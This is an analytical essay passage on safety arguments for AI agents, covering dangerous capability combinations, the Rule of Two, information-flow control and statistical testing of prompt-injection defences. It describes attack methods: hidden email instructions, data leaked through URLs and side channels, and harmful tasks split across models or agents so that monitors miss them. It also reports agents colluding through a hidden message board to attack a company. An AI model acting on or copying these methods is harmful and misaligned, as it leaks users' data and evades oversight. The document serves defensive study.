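The figure counts dependencies whether or not they are dangerous. An assistant that needs both a price and a visa check to book a flight counts as much as one that needs both a file and a mail account to leak a secret, and most of the dependencies are probably ordinary work. Still, the figure suggests that developers can't assume every outcome comes from a single capability. An automatic method identified the dependencies in ToolBench. To check it, two people labelled a sample of 50 records, and they largely agreed with each other. The same team processed both collections, and Spera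 planned to repeat the analysis on two others with independent labels.

### How many combinations are dangerous

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to count dangerous combinations directly. They collected 1,520 skills from a public registry called ClawHub. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. A scanner searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. The researchers also drew up ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files together with sending data out.

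Of the 1,520 skills, 651 contained none of the forbidden combinations alone. These form 211,575 pairs, and the scanner flagged 22.25% of them because the two skills together had a forbidden combination. Many of the flags were false alarms. The scanner could count a sentence like "no API keys needed" as evidence that a skill handled keys. The researchers therefore sampled 200 flags, had two AI models assess each one, and then had a person make the final decision. After weighting the sample to match all the flags, they estimated that about 18% of the flags were correct, with a plausible range of 11% to 27%.

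That works out at roughly 4% of all pairs, or about 8,600, if the flags on a pair tend to be right or wrong together. This is a lot for someone who installs many skills. Ten skills form 45 pairs, and if those were typical of the registry, one or two would be dangerous by this measure on average.

The estimate is rough. Only one person judged the sample, and seeing the models' verdicts first may have influenced their decisions. The researchers looked only at pairs, so they would have missed any danger that needed three skills. They also assumed that all the skills run in one shared session, but some products keep them apart.

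The scanner flagged each of the other 869 skills alone, because each already appeared to contain a forbidden combination. If the developer of such a skill had split it into two smaller ones, both might have passed. Whether a capability is safe alone therefore depends partly on how finely someone divides the functions. A company that extends an agent in very small steps could find every step harmless and still end up with an agent that it would have rejected as a single proposal.

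### Whether agents use the combinations they have

An agent that can do something harmful may never do it. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving six models the same risky request while varying their skills. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 11 of 18 with a dangerous pair of skills, and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. The dangerous combination makes the harm possible, but whether the models agreed seems to have depended on the request and the model. The test measured only the models' written replies, since they had no tools.

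Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, measured what agents did in a simulated environment. They used 150 cases, each pairing a skill that could find something, such as a device or a permission setting, with another that could act on it. They counted a trial as harmful only if the agent acted on the same thing it had found. The average rate of harmful trials was between 0% and 1.4% when the agent had one skill at a time. With both skills and an ordinary work request, it was 33.6%.

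An agent with only the first skill cannot act on anything, so the definition of harm almost guarantees a low rate, which makes the contrast less surprising. The differences between models are more informative. With both skills, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. In Spera's framework, a rule always applies when its inputs are present, but with real agents it may apply rarely or nearly every time, depending on the model. A company that switches models may change which combinations are dangerous in practice, even if it keeps the same list of capabilities.

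Xie and colleagues also found a kind of interaction that a list of capabilities would not show. They asked agents to install harmful software, sometimes after another skill had reviewed it favourably. Across five models, the average rate of harmful installations was 1.1% without the review and 83.9% with it. The agents could already install software, but the review made them more willing to install harmful software. For the office assistant, a function that checks attachments for viruses might similarly make the model less careful about whom it sends them to. A developer would have to run the functions together to see this effect.

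These environments were simulations, and the researchers chose the cases to show the problem, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

### Harmful tasks split between safe models

Capabilities that are dangerous in combination can belong to different agents, even ones from different companies. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who split a harmful task between two models. They give a difficult but innocent-looking part to a very capable model that refuses harmful requests, and an easy but openly harmful part to a weaker model that rarely refuses.

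In one experiment, the researchers wrote 100 programming tasks with the help of an AI model and paired each with three security flaws, for a total of 300 cases. The aim was to produce a working program that contained the flaw. The strong model Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and the weaker Llama 2 70B succeeded in at most about 3% of cases. Together they succeeded in 43%. Splitting the task into the same steps but giving both steps to one model helped very little, so the success came from combining the models and not just from dividing the work.

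They report this pair because the gain was the largest. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, already succeeded in 24% of cases alone and reached 50% with Claude 3 Opus, so it was hardly safe on its own. The programming tasks were also artificial, and another AI model judged the results. Even so, errors in judging are unlikely to explain a jump as large as 3% to 43%, and replacing either model with a better one generally increased the success rate.

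In these experiments, a safety case claiming that the strong model never produces harmful output could have been correct, and the attacker would still have benefited from the model's help. In Spera's terms, some of the inputs to the dangerous rule lie outside the developer's system. The developer cannot remove them, and another company can add more by releasing a new model.

Attackers have also split tasks between copies of a single model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude for espionage by breaking the campaign into parts that looked harmless and giving them to separate agents. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) that Anthropic's monitoring failed when the group divided the work this way.

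Anderson argues more broadly that a group of agents may lack a safety property that every member has. For example, each agent may accept correction from people while the group does not. He also discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, shared methods through a hidden message board and cited each other's behaviour as a reason to continue. The incident is weaker evidence that safe agents become unsafe together, because OpenAI had switched off monitoring for the test and used models that refused less than usual. Anderson notes that the agents that found the message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

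The espionage case suggests that a developer who wants to catch divided tasks would need a monitor that connects the work of several agents. If each agent's work looks innocent, a monitor that reads one agent's actions at a time would find nothing wrong, however accurate it is. When the attacker uses models from different companies, no single company can see all of the work.

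## Limits on which capabilities an agent may combine

A developer can keep a separate safety argument for each capability and add rules about which capabilities an agent may have at the same time. Some of these rules are short enough to remember, while others need software that tracks every piece of text the agent handles.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against the combination that endangered the office assistant's files: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of prompt injection attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. He thinks people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding having all three capabilities together.

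Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the warning from stolen data to other kinds of damage. It names three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state (alter something, such as a calendar or a database) or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these within a session. Each session starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

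Meta's main example is an e-mail agent that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. The developer can remove A by letting the agent read only mail from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The developer can remove C by letting the agent write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft.

### The office assistant under the Rule of Two

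| Step | Properties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the employee's files | B, and also A if outsiders wrote some of the files | Passes |
| Opens web pages | A and B | Passes, if opening a page cannot carry information out |
| Sends messages | A, B and C | Passes only with supervision, which the employee provides by approving each message |
| Acts unattended | A, B and C | Fails |

The company might object that its mail gateway blocks outside addresses, so the assistant lacks C even when nobody is watching. Meta's example supports this, since Meta counts restricting an agent to trusted recipients as removing C. But this reading is generous, because planted text could still make the assistant send a colleague a false payment request.

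The company could also split the night's work into two stages. Meta allows an agent to change its configuration during a session if the change cannot be reversed. The assistant could first search the web without access to any files, then lose its connection to the outside before opening the files and writing drafts for the employee to send in the morning.

Applying the rule to each session separately leaves a gap. Suppose the assistant saves notes from a hostile web page and reads them the next day, in a session with access to files and mail but not the web. That second session appears to have only B and C, but the notes bring the attacker's text back in. The company would have to treat anything the assistant wrote after reading untrusted text as untrusted too.

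The third step also depends on employees reading what they approve, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved clearly dangerous commands. Meta acknowledges that a compliant design can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

### Willison's objection

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers more than data theft, but he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to anything private.

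Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can make only changes that don't matter much, for instance in a sandbox. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply largely answers the objection, but it changes how a developer has to count the properties. An employee's mail account is a sensitive system because colleagues trust what comes from it, so the send function has both B and C. If the assistant also reads web pages, it has all three properties, even if it can't open any files. A company that assigned one property to each tool would miss this.

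Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover mistakes that involve no attacker. The calendar agent that told colleagues about a medical appointment could have fully complied with the rule.

### Tools that do more than their names suggest

An agent sends information when it opens a web page, because the site receives the requested address, and an address can contain data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives an example in which an attacker uses a hostile page to persuade the agent to open an address on the attacker's site that ends with private data, then reads that data in the site's logs. Loading an image can leak data in the same way.

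In its argument for letting the assistant send messages, the company assumed that opening a page could not leak file contents. Unless the company prevents such leaks, the assistant has all three properties starting at the second step, before it has a mail account.

Attackers could exploit this in a product people were using. The Record reported an attack that the researchers Nakibly and Babo found against Deep Research, a ChatGPT function that researches questions for its user. An ordinary-looking e-mail contained white text instructing the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and then open a supposed staff directory that belonged to the attacker. The attack did not require a function for sending mail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) prints a very similar e-mail, which worked 50% of the time in testing.

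A list of trusted sites helps only partly, because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere. OpenAI instead keeps an index of addresses that its crawler has found on the public web without access to any user's conversations. The agent may open these addresses automatically, since an address that was already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. For any other address, the agent looks for a different site or the user sees a warning. The pages may still contain planted text, so this check restricts C but not A.

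A single tool can combine the whole trifecta. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read issues anyone may file, access private code, and publish proposed changes.

A tool's description may also leave out what its code does. *ACaM* (2026), which proposes working out an agent's capabilities from its code, calls this capability laundering. To test the method, the researchers made 14 variants of existing agents, adding hidden ways to leak data but leaving the tool descriptions unchanged. In some variants, a tool silently posted the data to a website. A company that classified these tools by their descriptions would have approved them.

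### The closure check

The Rule of Two is in effect a single combination rule about three broad properties. The closure calculation can handle many specific ones, and a developer can rerun it for each extension:

1. Add the new capability, along with every rule that involves it.
2. Recompute everything the agent could reach.
3. Refuse the extension if the result includes a forbidden outcome.

Suppose the office assistant can read files, and the company has written five rules. The last two lead to forbidden outcomes:

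- Open any web page → receive planted instructions.
- Open any web page → send data outside.
- Open known public addresses → receive planted instructions.
- Read files + receive planted instructions + send data outside → leak a file.
- Send messages without approval + receive planted instructions → defraud a colleague.

The company considers four extensions in order and keeps those that pass:

| Proposed extension | What else the assistant could then reach | Decision |
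|---|---|---|
| Open any web page | Planted instructions, sending data outside, a leaked file | Refuse |
| Open known public addresses | Planted instructions | Accept |
| Send messages to colleagues with approval | Nothing | Accept |
| Send messages to colleagues without approval | A defrauded colleague | Refuse |

The company should also run the check when it learns of a new rule. If it had granted access to all web pages before anyone realised that a request can carry data, adding the second rule would show that the existing assistant was already unsafe. Spera shows that if the agent can't yet reach all the inputs of a new rule, the closure stays the same, so the company doesn't need to recompute it.

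With 30 capabilities and outcomes, and 500 rules of up to three inputs each, the calculation takes about 1,500 steps, which a computer finishes in far less than a second. Most of the effort goes into writing the rules.

The check's main weakness is that it finds only combinations that someone has written down. Without the second rule, it would have accepted access to any web page, even with no error in the calculation. It also treats every barrier as perfect. The table accepts messages with approval because no rule mentions an employee who approves without reading. If the company added such a rule, the check would refuse the function altogether, since a rule can't apply only some of the time.

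A passed check is still useful evidence in the argument for one capability. But the list of rules describes the whole agent, so someone has to maintain it across the separate arguments.

### Information-flow control

Another approach follows the data, so that nobody has to predict each combination of tools. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system of this kind from Microsoft called FIDES. It works in three stages:

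1. Label each piece of data by its origin. One label lists who may read it, and another marks it as trusted or untrusted. A web page is public and untrusted, while a payroll file is trusted but only certain staff may read it.
2. Carry the labels along. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, so is the summary.
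3. Check the labels before an action. One policy permits a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. Another permits a message only if every recipient may read everything in it.

Ordinary software does the checking, so the result doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. Under the second policy, the contents of a payroll file can't go to an outsider by mail, through a web form, or through a tool the company adds later, as long as someone has labelled the data and the tool correctly.

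Applied naively, the first policy would severely limit an agent. Once the agent had read a single untrusted e-mail, everything in its context would count as untrusted, and it could no longer send anything. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, which the main model can refer to by name without seeing the contents. If a user asks for a summary of three e-mails to be sent to a colleague, the main model fetches the e-mails, has a second model with no tools write the summary, and sends it without reading it. An attacker could still spoil the summary but couldn't choose who receives it.

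Some tasks depend on the content of the text, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an e-mail contains a request for one. For these tasks, the researchers' design limits the second model to answering yes or no, which is too little to carry an attacker's instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policy checks on. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding the text was not enough by itself.

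However, the researchers applied the "untrusted" label to every type of data that the benchmark's attacks used. The result is strong evidence that FIDES enforces labels when they are correct, but a real company would have to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

FIDES also restricts only direct flows of data, so an attacker may still learn private information from which actions the agent takes. For example, an attacker could publish 26 pages, one for each letter, and read a password from the order in which the agent opens them. OpenAI's address check has the same gap if all 26 pages are in its index. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter property that would close this gap, but it would essentially ban any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private.

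### The cost in usefulness

Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the Rule of Two, such as background jobs where asking a person is disruptive. The unattended office assistant is one of these. The AgentDojo results give some idea of what information-flow control costs when nobody is attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
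|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for instance, ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is also how an attack works. Others happened because the model, GPT-4o, confused the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models should keep reducing failures caused by confusion, but a policy that blocks instructions from untrusted files will still block legitimate ones.

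Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons miss a benefit. In practice, an agent without these checks has to ask a person before each consequential action, whereas FIDES asks only when an action fails a check. They therefore counted the tasks that agents finished without human help. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own version, which tells the model about the policies so that it can plan around them, finished 59.1%.

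This is probably the most useful result for the office assistant's last step. Overnight, the company could let the assistant complete whatever passes the checks and leave the rest until morning.

Kolluri and colleagues also let the user endorse a document. If a trustworthy e-mail lists ten jobs, the user can approve the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions separately. That should reduce fatigue, but a careless endorsement would let all ten actions through. The researchers assume that a human reviewer would stop any harmful action, a far stronger assumption than the experiments on approval support.

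The system in *ChainCaps* (2026) seems to interfere much less with harmless tasks. Each piece of data carries a list of permitted destinations, which can shrink but never grow as the data passes from tool to tool. On 82 tasks with five models, this cut the success rate of attacks from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and agents still completed 96–100% of harmless tasks. The tasks differ from AgentDojo's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The protection depends on accurate descriptions of the tools and covers only data that passes through the system's checkpoint.

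### Measuring which combinations matter

*Unsafe Only in Combination*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how much danger a combination adds. It turns existing security tests into matched variants of the same task, which differ only in chosen elements such as untrusted text, private data or a way to send information out.

Matching harmful and harmless test tasks matters because they usually differ in several ways at once. *AgentBoundary* (2026) points out that one task may look riskier, demand more ability and break a rule that the other doesn't, so nobody can tell which difference changed the agent's behaviour. Including or leaving out each of three ingredients gives eight variants of each task. If attacks succeeded 1% of the time with any two ingredients and 30% with all three (invented figures), nearly all of the risk would come from the full combination.

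The ICML researchers then built a shield that gives each dangerous combination a weight. When the agent proposes an unsafe tool call, the shield looks for the smallest change that would make it acceptable. Across three benchmarks, the shield reduced the success rate of attacks from 27.03% with no defence to 1.18%. On tasks that depend on context, it also preserved more usefulness than defences based on information flow. One of the benchmarks, *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), is designed around open-ended tasks. The researchers held its tasks back for the final test, so the shield was not simply fitted to the attacks it faced there.

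This is a large improvement, but it isn't the kind of guarantee FIDES offers when its labels are correct. At 1.18%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also adapt to the defence they face. Willison reports that a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences in this way. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers reported success rates near zero for the majority.

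## What a passed set of scenarios can show

The company's argument for letting the office assistant send messages lists four test scenarios, including moving a meeting that clashes with a medical appointment. Passing all four is some evidence that the function is safe, but employees will use it in thousands of situations the scenarios don't cover.

Carmakers have worked on this problem for longer than AI developers. The standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) addresses it for driving functions that can be dangerous even when nothing in them has broken. It defines a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings, including the road, the weather and everyone present, and a scenario as a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events. A scenario may contain a triggering condition, which is a circumstance that sets off a dangerous reaction. In one of the standard's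 examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

For the office assistant, a scene would include the open files, the calendar and the text in the model's context. A scenario would run from the employee's request to the assistant's last action. In the meeting scenario, the triggering condition is a calendar entry that reveals an illness.

### Three measures of coverage

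*SCOUT* (2025), a framework for checking driving data, defines scenario coverage as the degree to which a data set contains the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards of the operating domain. It adds that exposing a system to every unsafe event is usually impractical. Developers therefore have to measure coverage against something they can count.

Hazards are the simplest thing to count. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers list a function's possible weaknesses and the conditions that could trigger them, then write a concrete scenario for each. Coverage is the share of listed hazards that have a test. The office assistant already scores 100%, since the company listed four hazards and wrote a scenario for each. But the company didn't list the hazard of a message that was true when the assistant wrote it and false by the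 time the employee approved it, and leaving a hazard off the list doesn't lower the score.

Many failures occur only when several conditions hold at once, so a developer can also count the combinations of conditions that the scenarios cover. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the example of a word processor with ten formatting options, such as bold and underline, that are each on or off. The options have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, but 13 tests are enough to try every combination of settings for any three options.

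Thirteen tests are enough because each one covers many cases. There are 120 ways to choose three options out of ten, and each set of three can be on or off in eight ways, which makes 960 cases. Each test sets all ten options, so it covers 120 of those cases. Eight tests would be enough if they never repeated a case, but some repetition is unavoidable. The 13 tests cover 100% of the three-way cases but only 1.3% of the combinations of all ten options, so a coverage figure means little unless the developer says what it counts.

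The reason for stopping at three is empirical. In a NASA database system that NIST examined, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of at most two values triggered 93%, and combinations of at most three triggered 98%. None of the failures NIST studied needed more than six. However, these were conventional programs, which usually respond the same way to the same input. For an agent, a condition such as "the web page contains a hidden request" can be met by countless different texts, and a text that fails to mislead the model once may succeed the next time. A three-way set is still a good way to choose scenarios for the office assistant, because it would combine private files, planted text and an outgoing message, which together can leak a file.

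A developer can also measure coverage as the share of expected use that the scenarios represent, which requires knowing how often each situation occurs. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) proposes estimating these frequencies from the sensors in customers' cars, because watching traffic from fixed points may not give a representative picture. Even if the scenarios represent 95% of the 1,000 messages that employees send through the assistant each day, the other 50 are of an untested kind and may include the most harmful.

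Records of past use have gaps too. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) proposes separate measures for whether scenarios cover the operating domain and whether they cover everything in the recorded driving. It applies the measures to more than 200,000 scenarios from one data set, but leaves measuring the completeness of the recordings to future work. This gap is a particular problem for a developer who is adding a capability, because logs of an assistant that could only read files don't show what employees will ask for once it can also send messages.

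### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they make the vehicle behave dangerously:

| | Vehicle behaves safely | Vehicle behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the scenario | Known, not hazardous | Known, hazardous |
| Engineers don't know the scenario | Unknown, not hazardous | Unknown, hazardous |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas. When engineers discover a dangerous scenario, it moves from unknown to known. If they then change the vehicle to handle it, the scenario is no longer hazardous. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how much harm they do.

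The standard requires different evidence for known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Engineers evaluate the known ones individually, but they have to use statistical testing to show that the risk from the unknown ones is low enough. Passing every known scenario therefore doesn't show how much danger remains in scenarios that nobody thought of.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe situations as the original part of this approach. However, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard gives no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk instead. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises the standard for assuming that developers can write complete enough specifications before releasing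 a vehicle.

If there are many rare triggers, it may be impossible to find enough of them by testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 triggers each occur once in a million uses. Together they cause a failure in 1% of uses. A tester who tries 1,000 uses will meet about ten of the triggers. If the developer fixes all ten, the failure rate falls only from 1% to 0.999%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that when hazards are distributed like this, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost more than a company can afford, even if the vehicle handles every known hazard well.

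Conventional software can have many faults of this sort. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### The rule of three

Statistical testing can put a limit on the failure rate without identifying the remaining hazards. Suppose an agent fails a fraction p of the time, and a tester runs it n times on independent, randomly chosen tasks. The chance that it passes every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

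1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees 300 passes and no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 runs only about 5% of the time. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

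The office assistant's four scenarios are too few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives a bound of 53%. Even if the company had drawn the four at random from real requests, passing them all would not rule out an assistant that fails half the time.

The rule assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the situations that will occur in use, in the same proportions, and that the system stays the same during and after the tests. The company's four scenarios don't meet the first assumption, because it chose them for looking dangerous rather than at random. Littlewood and Strigini add that a product's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and give the example of operating systems that are much more reliable at some sites than at others.

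Whether a bound is good enough depends on how often people use the function. An employee who sends 5,000 messages a year through an assistant with a 1% failure rate would send 50 bad ones. To show that there would be fewer than one a year, the company would need 15,000 passes in a row.

### Very rare failures

For the rarest failures, the number of tests needed becomes impractically large. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. That distance is 3 divided by the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

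That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate at that level within 20%, the developer would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish the cars' safety with respect to fatal crashes before developers sell them.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion about software by a different method. They calculate what someone with no earlier beliefs about a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing:

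chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of running for another 1,000. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no other evidence would have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it would run for another billion.

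Fixing the faults found in testing doesn't remove the difficulty. In the test records of one military-style command and control system, the estimated average time between failures was 289 units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability improved less than fourfold between those points, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. The common faults show up early, and the remaining ones take longer to find and each matters less. A fix can also add a new fault, and gaining confidence that it hasn't requires running the software for a long time again.

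These results apply when testing is the only evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini from a mailing list for safety engineers. Strigini defends RAND's conclusion on that same condition, and notes that the calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

Real mileage has since come close to RAND's figure. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's taxis had covered more than 220 million miles in five cities by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. That is strong evidence, but it came mostly from carrying passengers rather than from testing before release. Waymo (2026) also reported in June that its operating environment had "changed substantially" since its last analysis, for example through new airport service.

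The results for Atlanta show how much the answer depends on how severe the failure is. Over 5.4 million miles there, the taxis had 86% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark, a statistically significant difference. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. A driver no better than average would have had about a 30% chance of avoiding them all, so even a perfect record on serious crashes would have been weak evidence that the taxis were safer in this respect. Similarly, an agent developer will find that misdirected e-mails are common enough to count, but cases where an agent destroys a company's records are not.

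### 720 attacks without a success

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

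The rule of three gives two quite different bounds for each model:

| What counts as one test | Number without a success | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt | 720 | 0.4% |
| A scenario | 72 | 4% |

The smaller bound would be right if every attempt were an independent draw. But ten runs of one scenario use the same planted text, so if the model resists it once, it will probably resist it again. If all ten runs always ended the same way, nine of them would add no information and the test would amount to 72 draws. The correct bound is somewhere between the two. For a claim about new attacks, the 4% bound is the safer one to put in a safety case, because repeating the same attacks is no substitute for testing different ones.

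OpenAI's results in the same test support this. Attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with Codex's automatic review switched on. The success rate differed between tasks where the tools returned text and tasks where the agent worked from browser screenshots, so the 720 attempts weren't interchangeable. OpenAI released a new version of the review function shortly before Anthropic published the figures, so they may be out of date.

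The test also shows little about what auto mode adds. With all permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which is two successes in 2,160 if three models each faced all 720 attempts. Auto mode could hardly have improved on this. The zero successes with auto mode on are evidence that the models and auto mode together resist these attacks, but a poor classifier might have produced the same result.

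Neither bound covers an attacker who adapts. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, so no model in the test faced attacks designed for it. This made the comparison between companies fairer, but a real attacker can try a text on the current product, see what happens and rewrite it. Even if only one possible scenario in 10,000 works, an attacker who finds it can reuse it, and it may account for every real attack the following week.

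ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, and its statistical methods suit hazards like rain and unusual road signs, which don't change in response to the vehicle. A company could use these methods for the office assistant's ordinary mistakes. For text planted by attackers, it would need either evidence from people who keep attacking the current version or a barrier that limits the damage when an attack succeeds.

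### The same product on different scenarios

The choice of scenarios can affect the result more than their number. Before launch, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised, with a plausible range of about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found that auto mode missed 81%, with a range of 74% to 87%. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

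The evaluation used 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. The user's general intention was clear, but the prompt left out which items to change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the task was. The agents carried out 253 actions that changed something. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed, far more than the 0.4% Anthropic measured in ordinary sessions.

The researchers attribute the difference to the workload and say that the two results don't contradict each other. Both can be correct, because an error rate belongs to a product together with a set of tasks. Tests of auto mode between March and August 2026 produced a wide range of figures:

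| Dangerous cases tested | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's authorisation | 17% |
| Actions from deliberately ambiguous prompts | 81% |

Anthropic changed the product during those months, so the rows don't all describe the same version. But the first and third figures both date from the launch, and one is three times the other.

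To find the miss rate for its own staff, a company would have to know how often each kind of case occurs, because the overall rate is the average of the separate rates, weighted by frequency. Suppose every dangerous case is either clear or ambiguous, and auto mode misses 11% of the clear ones and 81% of the ambiguous ones. It then misses 18% overall if a tenth of the cases are ambiguous, and 46% if half are. A developer could report any figure between 11% and 81% by choosing the mixture of cases, even if every measurement were correct.

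A per-capability argument therefore needs to justify its choice of scenarios as well as report the result. The 52 real cases are closest to actual use, but they are few. There are more ambiguous prompts, but they represent actual use only where people write such prompts. Employees probably write them fairly often, since "tidy up the old drafts" is a normal request.

### Tuning and held-out sets

Suppose an agent fails 12 of 300 scenarios. The developer corrects those 12 failures and runs the set again, and the agent passes all 300. The rule of three would give a bound of 1% on the failure rate only if the scenarios were still a random sample of situations the agent might meet, and they no longer are, because the developer has adjusted the agent to pass them. If each correction fixed only the particular case, the failure rate in use is still about 4%.

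Testers can avoid this with a held-out set, which the developer never sees. Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, did so in a two-week trial of auto mode. According to Anthropic, the trial went as follows:

1. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and looked for ones that the classifier missed.
2. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, along with recommendations.
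3. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects.
4. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set that Anthropic had never had access to.

After the changes, the classifier caught about half of the attacks in the held-out set that it had previously missed. This is good evidence that the changes improved the classifier in general, because Anthropic couldn't have fitted the changes to attacks it hadn't seen. The classifier also missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught, so the changes caused some new failures, as Littlewood and Strigini would expect.

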